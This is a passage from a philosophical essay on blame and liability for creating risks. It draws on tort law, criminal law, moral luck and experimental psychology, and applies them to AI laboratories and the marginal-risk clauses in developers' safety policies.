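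The United States Supreme Court reached a similar result in *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked the files of 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. The 1,853 people whose files the agency had sent to businesses could seek damages. The other 6,332 could not, because a risk of future harm was not enough for a damages claim in the federal courts. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, and who would ordinarily have no reason to sue. But the Court accepted that someone who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask a judge to stop it.

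Some American states are more willing to compensate patients whose doctors reduce their chances of a better outcome. Jotwell's review of Oberdiek's work on risk describes a slow but steady increase in the number of states that accept some form of "loss of a chance" claim, and cites this as evidence that the intuition behind his theory is deeply rooted.

### Liability and moral responsibility

We should be careful about drawing moral conclusions from these cases. In May 2006, a company in Corus's position owed a fraction of the damages, and by the end of the year it owed all of them. It can hardly have become more blameworthy in those months for what it did in 1962. Its liability grew because Parliament had decided that when some employers could not pay, the others should bear the loss instead of the victims.

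Concerns of this kind also help explain why people who are only at risk cannot sue. Lord Hoffmann said in *Barker* that the majority in *Gregg v Scott* had no conceptual objection to treating an increased risk as damage, but was concerned that doing so would have extended the *Fairchild* exception to every case of medical negligence, and perhaps further. Lady Hale added that tort law generally exists to make people pay for the damage they have done, not to punish them for how they behaved. So the laboratories may have wronged the farmer even if he lost his case.

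The cases can still count as evidence about what people think is fair. The judges in *Fairchild* knew that the ordinary test would let every employer escape liability, and most people would probably agree with them that this was unjust. A moral theory on which none of the employers was to blame would have to explain why. But the judges were thinking about sick men and their families, and it is much less clear that they would have felt the same pressure if nobody had become ill.

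### Making a small accident pay for a large risk

Tort law is less able to deter catastrophes than smaller harms. A company that may have to pay for the harm it does has a reason to be careful, but it cannot pay more than it and its insurers have, and nobody can sue it after human extinction. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident which reveals that its developer was running a risk too large to insure, the court should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk.

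Suppose that releasing a system carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, an expected cost of $1 million. The system also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a minor accident that would reveal the same danger. If the court adds $100 million to the damages after such an accident, the developer faces an expected penalty of $1 million before the release, equal to the expected cost of the disaster.

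The developer would then pay for having created a risk, even though the disaster had not happened. But somebody would still have to be hurt first, so a dangerous developer that never has a minor accident would pay nothing. Courts would also need to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. And in the United States, as Wright notes, the Supreme Court ruled in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should focus on the harm to the person suing rather than to others, which would make it difficult to base them on a danger to everyone.

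If the three laboratories have the same flaw, the court would also have to decide how much of the risk each is liable for. All three would pay nothing if each were liable only for the risk it adds, and together they would pay three times over if each were liable for the whole. Under the approach in *Barker*, each could instead pay for a share.

### Crimes that need no injury

Shooter, who played Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, would probably owe no compensation but could go to prison. In *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, Moore lists reckless endangerment among the "inchoate" crimes, along with attempts and conspiracies. A person can commit one of these without causing the harm the law is meant to prevent. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly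 doing something that "places or may place" another in danger of death or serious injury.

The researcher could object that her work places nobody in danger, because the other laboratories would have kept the danger just as high without it. A prosecutor would then need to argue that she had contributed to the danger without making a difference to it, which would raise the philosophical dispute again. She could also argue that she wasn't reckless, because recklessness under the Code requires a risk that is unjustifiable as well as substantial, and her work may produce new medicines.

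Legislators can avoid the first problem by banning a dangerous kind of conduct. A prosecutor who shows that a driver was over the legal alcohol limit doesn't also have to show that the driver made the road more dangerous. Similarly, a rule against leaving boxes on a fire escape would apply to the third tenant as much as to the first two.

In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) relies on the comparison with drunk driving to propose a new international crime called postericide. She defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity", meaning conduct of a kind that creates or worsens an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. Many countries punish people for endangering others, but McKinnon finds no precedent for such a crime in international criminal law. A court could try the offence while people were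 still alive, whereas after an extinction nobody would be left to hold anyone responsible.

An ordinary researcher might not be a likely defendant. McKinnon expects that only groups such as states and multinational companies could engage in this kind of conduct, and that courts would need further principles to decide which individuals should answer for it. She also says that people who emit greenhouse gases in their daily lives do nothing wrongful. The head of a laboratory seems a better candidate, but it isn't obvious that the third laboratory to share a flaw makes an extinction mechanism any worse. As with drunk driving, a court could ask whether building systems with that flaw is the kind of conduct that creates such a mechanism.

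A prosecutor would also have to show that the danger was serious enough. McKinnon does not require an exact probability. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks we can set precise probabilities aside if the possible loss is massive, prevention would not cost too much, and the loss is likely enough. For the last condition, we must understand well how the loss would come about and see the conditions for it building up. Climate change fits this much better than AI, which McKinnon herself places among the dangers for which we have far less evidence and reliable theory. (A related proposal, in *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity*, concerns the intentional destruction of humanity, so it would not cover people who are merely reckless.)

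### Accomplices who were not needed

Criminal law has also long dealt with people who help with something that would have happened anyway. According to *Criminal Liability for Loss of a Chance*, courts have never required an accomplice's help to be a but-for cause of the crime. They have asked whether the help deprived the victim of "a single chance at life". The idea goes back to an 1894 Alabama case about a judge named Tally, who knew that some men had set out to kill another man and stopped a telegraph operator from delivering a warning. The victim might have died even if the warning had reached him, but without it he had one less chance to survive.

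Moore treats accomplices who raise the chance of a crime separately from those who help to cause it. Suppose a servant leaves a window open for a burglar, who doesn't notice it and breaks down the door. The servant made the burglary more likely to succeed, but the open window played no part in it. On Moore's approach, we can ask whether raising the chance is enough to make the servant answerable, without treating him as a cause of the burglary.

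Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, replies that all accomplices contribute causally, though indirectly, through what the main offender does. He agrees with Moore that a cause need not be necessary for its effect. For Gardner, the servant would presumably be guilty at most of trying to help. If the researcher's code ended up in a product that nobody used, Moore could say that she had raised the chance of a disaster, whereas Gardner would find no causal contribution to one.

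Under current law, she is not an accomplice to anything. Her laboratory hasn't committed a crime that she could have helped with, and Moore reports that, according to the textbooks, an accomplice must generally intend to help, not merely know that she is helping. Still, the rules about accomplices are hard to reconcile with the view that a contribution counts only if it changes the outcome. If the burglar had climbed through the window, the servant could not have defended himself by saying that the door would have been just as easy.

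### California's definition of a catastrophic risk

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, addresses risks from the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of such a model "will materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

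The wording matches one of the four relations between an act and a harm: running a chance of being part of what causes the harm. The harm does not have to happen. If "materially contribute" means what Lord Reid took it to mean in 1956, the developer also does not have to make the harm more probable than it would otherwise have been, though California's courts are free to read the phrase differently. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a risk that the developer's use of a model "could cause" the harm. That phrase is easy to read as a but-for test, which would let a developer leave out any disaster that its rivals would have caused anyway.

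Goodwin also lists exclusions, including harm to which the model did not materially contribute and risks from information that is already publicly accessible. The second exclusion lets a developer argue that people could have found the information anyway, but it doesn't cover other things a model might do.

The definition determines what developers have to report. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, explains that large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The default is every three months, and the duty applies even if no accident has occurred. If the three laboratories share a flaw, each could add nothing to the overall danger and still have a catastrophic risk to report. But the duty falls on the companies, and the law's definition does not settle how much blame, if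 any, their researchers deserve.

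## Blame when the catastrophe does not happen

Suppose the researcher stays at her laboratory until she retires, and the technology proves safe. Now suppose instead that a hidden fault in the design kills millions of people. Most of us would blame her far more in the second case, even though she made the same choices for the same reasons and had no control over the fault.

We can blame someone for an act and also for its result. The researcher's act is carrying on with dangerous work when she could have left, and the result, if the catastrophe happens, is the deaths. If nobody dies, we can blame her only for the act, unless the risk itself counts as a result. How much less blame she then deserves depends on how much, if anything, blame for a result adds to blame for the act.

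### Reckless drivers

In *Moral Luck* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes a drunk driver who swerves on to the pavement. If the pavement is empty, he and others will reproach him much less severely than if he had killed somebody, even though he was equally reckless either way and could not control whether anyone was walking there. The difference is outcome luck, or luck in how one's act turns out. Similarly, a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked would blame himself only slightly if no child ever ran in front of him, but he would blame himself for a death if one did.

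These reactions conflict with the equally natural idea that we can't blame people for what is beyond their control. Nagel does not think we can simply give up either the reactions or the idea. An argument may persuade us that results are irrelevant, but we return to our old judgments as soon as it is over.

Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence, we seem to judge overall culpability by multiplying the person's fault by the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this would clear the lucky driver completely, which is not what he means. It also gives strange results for catastrophes. If a moment's inattention has a fault of 1 and a deliberate murder has a fault of 100, inattention that kills eight billion people would be 80 million times as bad as the murder.

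A good outcome can also seem to justify a decision. Nagel gives the example of a revolutionary who will be responsible for much pointless suffering if he fails, but will be vindicated if he succeeds. The head of a laboratory might hope that curing diseases will vindicate her in the same way. But Nagel adds that some things are so risky "that no results can make them all right", and surely this includes taking a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

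### Whether the deaths make anyone more to blame

Moore accepts that results affect how blameworthy we are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), he points out that we resent people more when they succeed in causing harm, and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm are more to blame. He denies that this makes blame a matter of luck in the ordinary sense of something freakish. For example, a gunman who hits his target is not unlucky merely because no hurricane blew his bullet off course.

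Gunnemyr defends a similar conclusion with two characters invented by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. George shoots Henry dead. Georg fires at Henrik in the same way, but a passing bird stops the bullet. Gunnemyr thinks Henry's mother could reasonably resent George for the rest of her life, whereas it would be excessive for Henrik's mother to resent Georg that long. If being blameworthy means deserving such reactions, George is more blameworthy than Georg.

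Some philosophers reply that a death is only evidence of how determined the killer was, or that we blame killers more harshly to reform them and deter others. Gunnemyr answers that everyone in the story knows what both men did, and that Henrik's mother has the stronger reason to want her son's attacker reformed, because Henrik is still alive. This answers both replies, but the example depends on a grieving mother. A stranger who read about the two men would feel sorrier for Henry's family, but it is less obvious that the stranger should also think worse of George.

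Zimmerman thinks that George is to blame for more things than Georg, since George is to blame for a death, but that he is not more blameworthy. On this view, the researcher is equally blameworthy in both versions of her life, but in the one where people die, she is also to blame for their deaths.

Zimmerman takes the idea much further. A sneeze at the wrong moment could have kept Georg from firing, and that would have been luck too. So he concludes that people are to blame to the same degree if they would freely have done the same thing in other circumstances. By this reasoning, a farmer who has never heard of the laboratories is as much to blame as the researcher if he would have taken her job given the chance. Few people will accept that. Gunnemyr objects that what we would have done in other circumstances is itself beyond our control, so Zimmerman has abandoned the idea he started from.

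We can accept his distinction for results without taking it as far as he does. The encyclopedia notes that anyone who does this has to explain why luck in results differs from luck in circumstances. One possible explanation is that the researcher made the same decision in both versions of her life, while the farmer never made one.

We judge some decisions without looking at their results. The philosopher David Enoch gives the example of a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. Whether she chose sensibly depends on what she could tell about each player's chance of scoring, not on whether the ball went in. Enoch argues that we can assess moral choices the same way.

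Matthew Talbert argues against outcome luck by considering what we would need to know to measure blame. In one case, two assassins shoot a man whom either bullet would have killed. In another, two assassins shoot a hardier man, and it takes both bullets to kill him. Which pair contributed more to a death depends on the correct theory of causation, but it seems absurd that we would need to settle on a theory of causation before deciding how blameworthy the assassins are. Talbert concludes that the size of a causal contribution does not affect the degree of blame, and that the outcome therefore does not affect it either.

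If he is right, whether the researcher would be a cause of a catastrophe affects what she would be to blame for, but not how much she would be to blame. His argument is more convincing about small differences in contribution than about whether someone contributed at all. Many people would think less badly of George if they learned that somebody else's bullet had killed Henry.

### Responsibility for what is internal to a person

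Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, argues that praise and blame depend only on what is internal to a person, so the consequences of her action do not affect them. Her awareness and her control over her action both matter, since he treats control as internal too. Her motives and how much she cares may also matter.

Demirtas concludes that "no one is responsible for what AI does", because what an AI system does is at most a consequence of what people do. On his view, a researcher can still be fully to blame for choosing to continue work that she knew was dangerous. He also argues that his view does not rule out punishing people justly, or requiring them to make amends, when AI causes harm.

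The view suits pure risks well because nobody has to wait for a catastrophe before judging the researcher. However, on this view, the only difference between a person who has killed someone and a person who was merely willing to is what each may owe the victims. Zimmerman's distinction separates the two without making the killer more blameworthy.

### Not caring enough

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023), in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, ask what makes a person to blame for a particular thing, but leave open how much blame she deserves. On their account, roughly, a person is to blame for something bad if it happened because she did not care enough. More exactly, she is to blame for one outcome rather than another if the first is worse and her lack of care about what makes it worse caused it to happen instead of the second.

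A person is to blame for an outcome only if she cared too little about that outcome. Suzy throws a stone through an elderly couple's window because she wants to upset them, and the husband has a heart attack and dies. If she cared as much as she should about whether he lived, she is to blame for breaking the window and upsetting the couple, but not for his death. Similarly, a researcher who was careless only about her users' privacy would not be to blame for a catastrophe that her carelessness somehow led to.

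She can be to blame without having intended harm or even thought about it. A man who forgets his best friend's birthday because he doesn't care enough is to blame for forgetting. A researcher might likewise be to blame for never wondering what her system could do. But if she stayed after careful thought because her replacement would have been reckless, she may have cared as much as anyone could ask. On this account, she would then not be to blame for a catastrophe, even if her work helped cause it.

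A lack of care counts as a cause only if an unbroken process connects it to the outcome and it makes the outcome more secure, meaning that more would have had to be different to prevent it. Suppose Suzy breaks a window that Billy would have broken if she hadn't. Suzy is still to blame, because if she had cared enough, only Billy's attitude would still have had to be different for the window to survive. Billy is not to blame for the damage, because no process connects his attitude to it. Similarly, a willing replacement who never got the researcher's job is not to blame for what her work did. That seems more plausible than giving him half the blame, as the Shapley value did.

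Gunnemyr and Touborg also apply the account to the three boat owners whose toxic paint destroys a lake. One of them, Ann, says that her indifference made no difference, given that Beth and Claire didn't care either. If we accept this excuse, we must accept it from the others too, and then nobody is to blame for destroying the lake. The excuses also contradict one another. Ann treats Beth's indifference as fixed and her own as something that could have been different, while Beth does the opposite. Gunnemyr and Touborg therefore judge all three women against the possibility that each could have cared enough, and find each to blame.

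This argument is more persuasive about blame than about what to do. In deciding whether to resign, the researcher has to predict what the other laboratories will do, but when we judge everyone afterward, we have no reason to treat their choices as fixed and hers as open.

### What is left to blame in a pure risk

On this account, a person can be to blame only for something that actually happened. If there is no catastrophe, the researcher's indifference did not cause one. But Gunnemyr and Touborg also allow blame for acts, so we might blame her for staying at the laboratory rather than leaving.

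To blame the researcher for staying, we would have to show that staying was worse than leaving. Suzy's throw is worse than not throwing because it upsets the couple. If the technology was never going to hurt anybody, it is unclear what made staying worse. We could say that staying was worse because it was dangerous given her evidence. That seems right, but it adds something to the account.

Her attitude may be enough for blame even without that addition. In another of their cases, Suzy wants to kill five people tied to a railway track, and switches a runaway trolley onto the line where she thinks they are. The two lines join again before they reach the five, who would have died whatever she did. Gunnemyr and Touborg conclude that Suzy is not to blame for the deaths, though she may be to blame for intending to kill them. In the same way, a researcher who doesn't care whether her work kills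 people may be to blame for her indifference, however the technology turns out.

### Four researchers

To compare these views, imagine four researchers in four separate worlds. All of them know about the danger, care too little about it, and could easily find other work. Ada and Ben each work for the only laboratory in their world. Its technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the laboratory would close without them.

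In both Cleo's world and Dev's, three laboratories share a flaw that has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal. When Cleo and Dev decided to stay, it was still possible that enough of their colleagues would leave to close all three laboratories, so their work was non-superfluous in Nefsky's sense. But too few people left, and the risk would have been 10 per cent whatever Cleo or Dev had done.

| Researcher | Effect on the risk | What happens |
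|---|---|---|
| Ada | Raises it from zero to 10 per cent | The technology kills millions |
| Ben | Raises it from zero to 10 per cent | Nobody is hurt |
| Cleo | None, as things turned out | All three systems fail together and kill millions |
| Dev | None, as things turned out | Nobody is hurt |

| View | Are Ada and Cleo to blame for the deaths? | Are they more to blame than Ben and Dev? | Are Ada and Ben more to blame than Cleo and Dev? |
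|---|---|---|---|
| Results affect how much we are to blame | Yes, if they helped to cause them | Yes, if they helped to cause them | Possibly, if a larger contribution means more blame |
| Results affect only what we are to blame for (Zimmerman) | Yes | No | No, if Cleo and Dev would also have stayed in Ada's position |
| Only what is internal to us counts (Demirtas) | No | No | Only if their awareness or attitudes differed |
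| We are to blame for what our lack of care causes (Gunnemyr and Touborg) | Yes | The account leaves this open | The account leaves this open |

Cleo is the hardest case for people who think that results increase blame. The but-for test implies that she did not cause the deaths, so she is no more to blame than Dev. The NESS test implies that she did cause them, because her laboratory's failure was enough to kill people and her work was necessary for that failure. How much we blame her could therefore depend enormously on which test we choose, and Talbert finds that dependence very implausible.

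Most people will probably think that Ben behaved worse than Dev. What the two men believed may explain this better than the fact that Ben raised the risk and Dev didn't. Suppose Ben's manager had secretly arranged to replace him, so the laboratory would have stayed open without him. Ben would then have made no difference either, but he would hardly be less to blame, since he was still willing to create a one-in-ten chance of mass death that he thought depended on him. Dev's fault is still serious but smaller, because he was willing only to join in creating a risk that he thought would probably exist anyway.

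### If the risk is itself a harm

If being at risk is a harm, Ben and Dev harmed people even though nobody died. On the view that results increase blame, this harm makes Ben more blameworthy and narrows the gap between him and Ada. On Zimmerman's view, it gives Ben one more thing to be blamed for without making him more blameworthy. On Demirtas's view, it changes nothing, except perhaps that people who create a risk are more to blame if they know that risk is a harm.

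Whether being at risk is itself bad matters most for Gunnemyr and Touborg's account, because if it is, something bad actually happened. Ben is then to blame for people being in danger rather than safe, since they were in danger because he didn't care enough. Dev is also to blame, because his lack of care made the risk harder to remove. If everyone at his laboratory had cared enough, only the other two laboratories would still have had to close to remove it. But on the view that we harm people only by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, Ben harmed people and Dev did not.

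Treating risk as a harm does not remove luck from the judgment either, because whether a person has created a risk can depend on luck just as much as whether she has killed somebody. Suppose another laboratory's technology looked as dangerous as Ben's but contained an unknown safeguard that made it safe. If risk is an objective probability, the laboratory's staff exposed nobody to any risk and did none of this harm, though they were as careless as Ben.

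If creating the risk was a wrong without being a harm, we can still hold it against Ben and Dev.

### Whether to divide the blame

Thousands of people may work for Cleo's three laboratories. If each worker is to blame for the catastrophe, we could divide the blame among them or blame each of them for all of it.

Blame need not add up to a fixed total, unlike compensation, which has to be divided because the victims should receive it only once. When two assassins each fire a fatal bullet into the same man, each is fully a murderer. If we divided blame equally among a laboratory's staff, doubling the staff would halve each person's blame without making anybody safer. Even an equal share would be heavy, since each member of a staff of 4,000 would bear the blame for two million of eight billion deaths.

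People can all be to blame for the same outcome without being equally to blame. It would be absurd to blame the electrician as much as the head of the laboratory, who probably knew more, had more power to stop the work, and would have given up less by acting responsibly. Those differences justify blaming the head more, and they do not depend on how many other people worked there.

According to the encyclopedia, Carolina Sartorio and Sara Bernstein both hold that how responsible someone is can depend on how many others were involved. Demirtas argues that responsibility is not proportionate to causal contribution. His view seems better for a pure risk, where there are no deaths to divide. If a thousand people each don't care whether their work kills everyone, the indifference of the other 999 doesn't make any one of them less indifferent.

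### How people actually blame

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgments depend on what someone intended or on what happened. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) reports experiments, run on a public website, in which the scenarios varied whether a person wanted to cause harm, whether she believed she would cause it, and whether harm occurred. In one scenario, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. She may or may not want to burn her partner's hand, and may or may not think the heat will reach it. The partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time.

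Each participant read eight scenarios and answered one type of question about them on a seven-point scale, with 160 participants for each type. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
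| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Jenny's beliefs mattered most for every question. Whether anyone got hurt hardly affected how wrong participants thought her act was, but it substantially affected blame and punishment. Participants still blamed people who tried and failed to cause harm, contrary to an older theory in psychology that people assign blame only after finding someone who caused a harm.

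In a further experiment, harm always occurred, but sometimes from another source. For example, Jenny's partner lets go in time, then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned. People blamed the would-be attacker markedly less in these cases than when nobody got hurt. Cushman explains this by proposing that we judge in two ways, by looking for whoever caused a harm and by examining the state of mind behind an act. On this account, if somebody or something else caused the harm, we see that the attacker didn't cause it and clear her. If there is no harm, we don't look for a cause, so we judge her by her state of mind.

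If people judge laboratories in this way, they may blame a careless researcher less when a rival's system has caused a catastrophe than when no catastrophe has happened. That seems hard to justify, since the rival's disaster doesn't make her any more careful.

Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) asked people to compare a lucky and an unlucky agent. The great majority judged the two equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong, although judgments about punishment depended more on the outcome. When each participant saw only one of the two cases, those who read about the worse outcome assigned more blame. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all of that difference arose because they also thought the unlucky agent had been more negligent, which they seem to have inferred from the harm.

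Later work partly supports this explanation. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) repeated two earlier studies with 300 participants. In the scenarios, a man armed with a bat or a gun unintentionally kills a suspected intruder, who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. Participants' judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment depended substantially on how negligent they thought the man had been, and only slightly on who the victim was. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that chance outcomes affect how ethical people think a decision was. A review by Kupfer and colleagues (2026), *Mental states*, still describes outcomes as influencing moral judgments, partly because people infer what someone was thinking from what happened.

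These experiments mostly concern one person and one victim. David Lagnado, Tobias Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan (2013) studied groups, and found that people held a member more responsible if her contribution had seemed important beforehand and if she had come close to making a difference to the result. They measured closeness as 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would have made her act decisive. Ada scores 1 for creating the risk in her world, because the laboratory depended on her. Cleo's laboratory scores one-third, because the other two would have had to close before its decision could determine whether there was a risk. So people may blame Cleo less than Ada but still blame her to some degree.

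### What the experiments can show

No survey can establish that the researcher deserves less blame if she is lucky, because most people could be wrong about this, as they have been about other moral questions. But the findings matter for arguments that start from how we react, such as Moore's. His argument is weaker if people who compare two equally careless agents blame them equally, because the reaction he wants to explain may then come from a mistake about how careless the agents were. This doesn't refute his argument, since people still distinguish between the two agents when they consider punishment, and some philosophers think results matter even after careful comparison.

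The tendency to reason backwards from outcomes can also make us too lenient. If the technology proves safe, people may conclude that its builders were careful. An inquiry could guard against this by imagining a laboratory that had the same evidence and took the same precautions, but killed millions. If the inquiry's members would call that laboratory reckless, they should call the real one reckless too.

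## AI researchers, developers and the argument from marginal risk

An AI company could defend its work by arguing that its rivals were building much the same systems, so it had added little to the danger. This argument from marginal risk takes everyone else's conduct as given and judges a developer only by how much its own work adds to the risk.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, because he believed it would happen without him. They describe developers who fear a catastrophe but keep building as stuck in a collective action problem that only coordination between all the companies and governments involved could solve.

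### What the companies' own rules allow

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written versions of the argument into their policies on severe risks.

Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, said that if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could introduce at once, the company would promptly reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A rewrite in February 2026 ended the unconditional promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains that the total risk depends on several developers, and that the world might become less safe if one paused while others carried on without strong protections. The policy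 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that the company cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively low, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company thinks the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on such an analysis in deciding to go ahead, its regular risk reports must also cover, among other things, how its models and protections compare with competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer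 responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports assess both overall and marginal risk.

Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations, both involving models that could replace its own researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. It makes no such commitment when close competitors carry on regardless, as with the three laboratories, and says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

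OpenAI added a clause on marginal risk in an update to its *Preparedness Framework* reported in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even when OpenAI isn't using this clause, the group that reviews its safeguards considers the risk that other companies' systems already pose.

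OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it described Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had promised to develop the framework further but had not mentioned the clause.

The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer slows a race to the bottom but does not prevent it. If the least careful company weakens its safeguards again, every other company with such a clause may weaken its own to just above the new lowest level. The requirement about overall risk does little when companies share a flaw. Suppose company A releases its system without a safeguard that would make the flaw harmless. B and C can then drop the same safeguard without raising the overall risk. If A later restores its safeguard,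 the danger will remain because B and C still lack theirs. Neither B nor C raised the overall risk when it dropped the safeguard, but together they made the danger harder to remove.

The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition raises a similar problem. Anthropic may be unable to avoid the risk a competitor creates, but the competitor could avoid it, and could also call Anthropic's risk unavoidable. Gunnemyr and Touborg rejected the same excuse from the boat owners who poisoned the lake.

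### Two careless laboratories

Critics of marginal-risk reasoning compare AI developers to laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. If a laboratory's poor security gave it a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, nobody would think its carelessness acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless.

That is true, but the argument from marginal risk doesn't imply otherwise. If the two laboratories' leaks are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic in a month is 1.99 per cent, so the first laboratory still adds 0.99 points. Over a year, it raises the risk from 11.4 to 21.4 per cent. Someone who cared only about marginal risk would therefore want the first laboratory to close. The comparison instead refutes the idea that a risk is acceptable if other people are running one just as large. So a company can't show that its system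 adds little risk just by showing that the system is no more dangerous than its rivals'.

To test the argument itself, we need a case where the dangers overlap. Suppose both laboratories use the same model of air filter, which has a 1 per cent chance of a defect that would let the pathogen out of both buildings. If neither replaces its filters, the second laboratory adds nothing to the chance of a pandemic. I suspect most people would still expect it to replace them, but anyone who thinks Tom did nothing wrong by adding his load to the lake can reject that expectation, as long as the first laboratory is certain to keep its own filters.

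The critics also point out that there are only about three to ten companies at the frontier, depending on how we count. If together they created a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, each company's equal share would be between 1 and 3.3 percentage points. Dividing the risk among so few companies hardly makes it acceptable. As Scher and colleagues note, the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But a company's equal share of the risk is not its marginal risk, and the two can differ greatly.

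### Two developers or three

Suppose that three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and that any such system has a 10 per cent chance of being safe when it is built. The first one built determines whether everyone dies, because a safe system would prevent any dangerous ones that might follow. The probability that at least one developer builds such a system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. The first system has a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe, so the probability that everyone dies is 89.28 per cent.

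| Developers | Probability that somebody builds such a system | Probability of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk, although an equal share would be nearly 30. Because the three developers are alike, each can truthfully say that the risk would be only 2.88 points lower without it. Together, these amounts come to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points for which nobody takes responsibility.

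Each developer is equally likely to finish first, so each also has a 29.76 per cent chance of being the one whose system kills everyone. A developer that withdrew would reduce its own chance to zero but lower the total risk by only 2.88 percentage points. Someone who weighs the chance of being a cause, as Barry and Øverland do, will think the developer has a very strong reason to withdraw, while someone who counts only effects on the total risk will think the reason is about a tenth as strong. Even so, with eight billion lives at risk, withdrawing would prevent about 230 million deaths in expectation.

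The third developer adds so little risk because the risk was already so high. If each developer instead posed an independent 1 per cent risk, the third would add 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the 2.97 per cent total. So when the risks are independent, the excuse of adding little risk works best for developers who join the most dangerous races, which should make us suspicious of it.

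### Joining to make things safer

Some people who build these systems say that they reduce the risk, because they are more careful than whoever would otherwise lead the field. This is a better defence than saying that they add little to the risk. Anthropic gives a version of it when it warns that if responsible developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones could no longer do the same safety research.

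The example shows how this could be true. Suppose the third developer has a 40 per cent chance of making its system safe, while the other two still have 10 per cent. If it joins, it may finish first and prevent the others from doing harm. The probability of catastrophe is then 79.4 per cent, 7 percentage points lower than if it had stayed out. Joining would lower the probability as long as the third developer's chance of making its system safe was above about 19 per cent.

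These figures assume that the other two carry on as before. If the careful developer's arrival made them hurry, and their chances of making a system safe fell from 10 per cent to 5, it would lower the total risk by less than 4 points. If their chances fell to zero, it would lower the risk by less than half a point. An ordinary third developer would also add more risk if its arrival made everyone hurry. If all three had only a 5 per cent chance of making a system safe, the probability of catastrophe would be 94.2 per cent, and the newcomer would have added 7.8 points instead of 2.88.

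By joining, the careful developer also takes on a 19.8 per cent chance of killing everyone itself. If avoiding being a cause mattered more than reducing the total risk, it should stay out, even though everyone would be in more danger. Beckers ranks the total risk first, which implies that the developer should join. I think Beckers is right about this case, if the figures are right.

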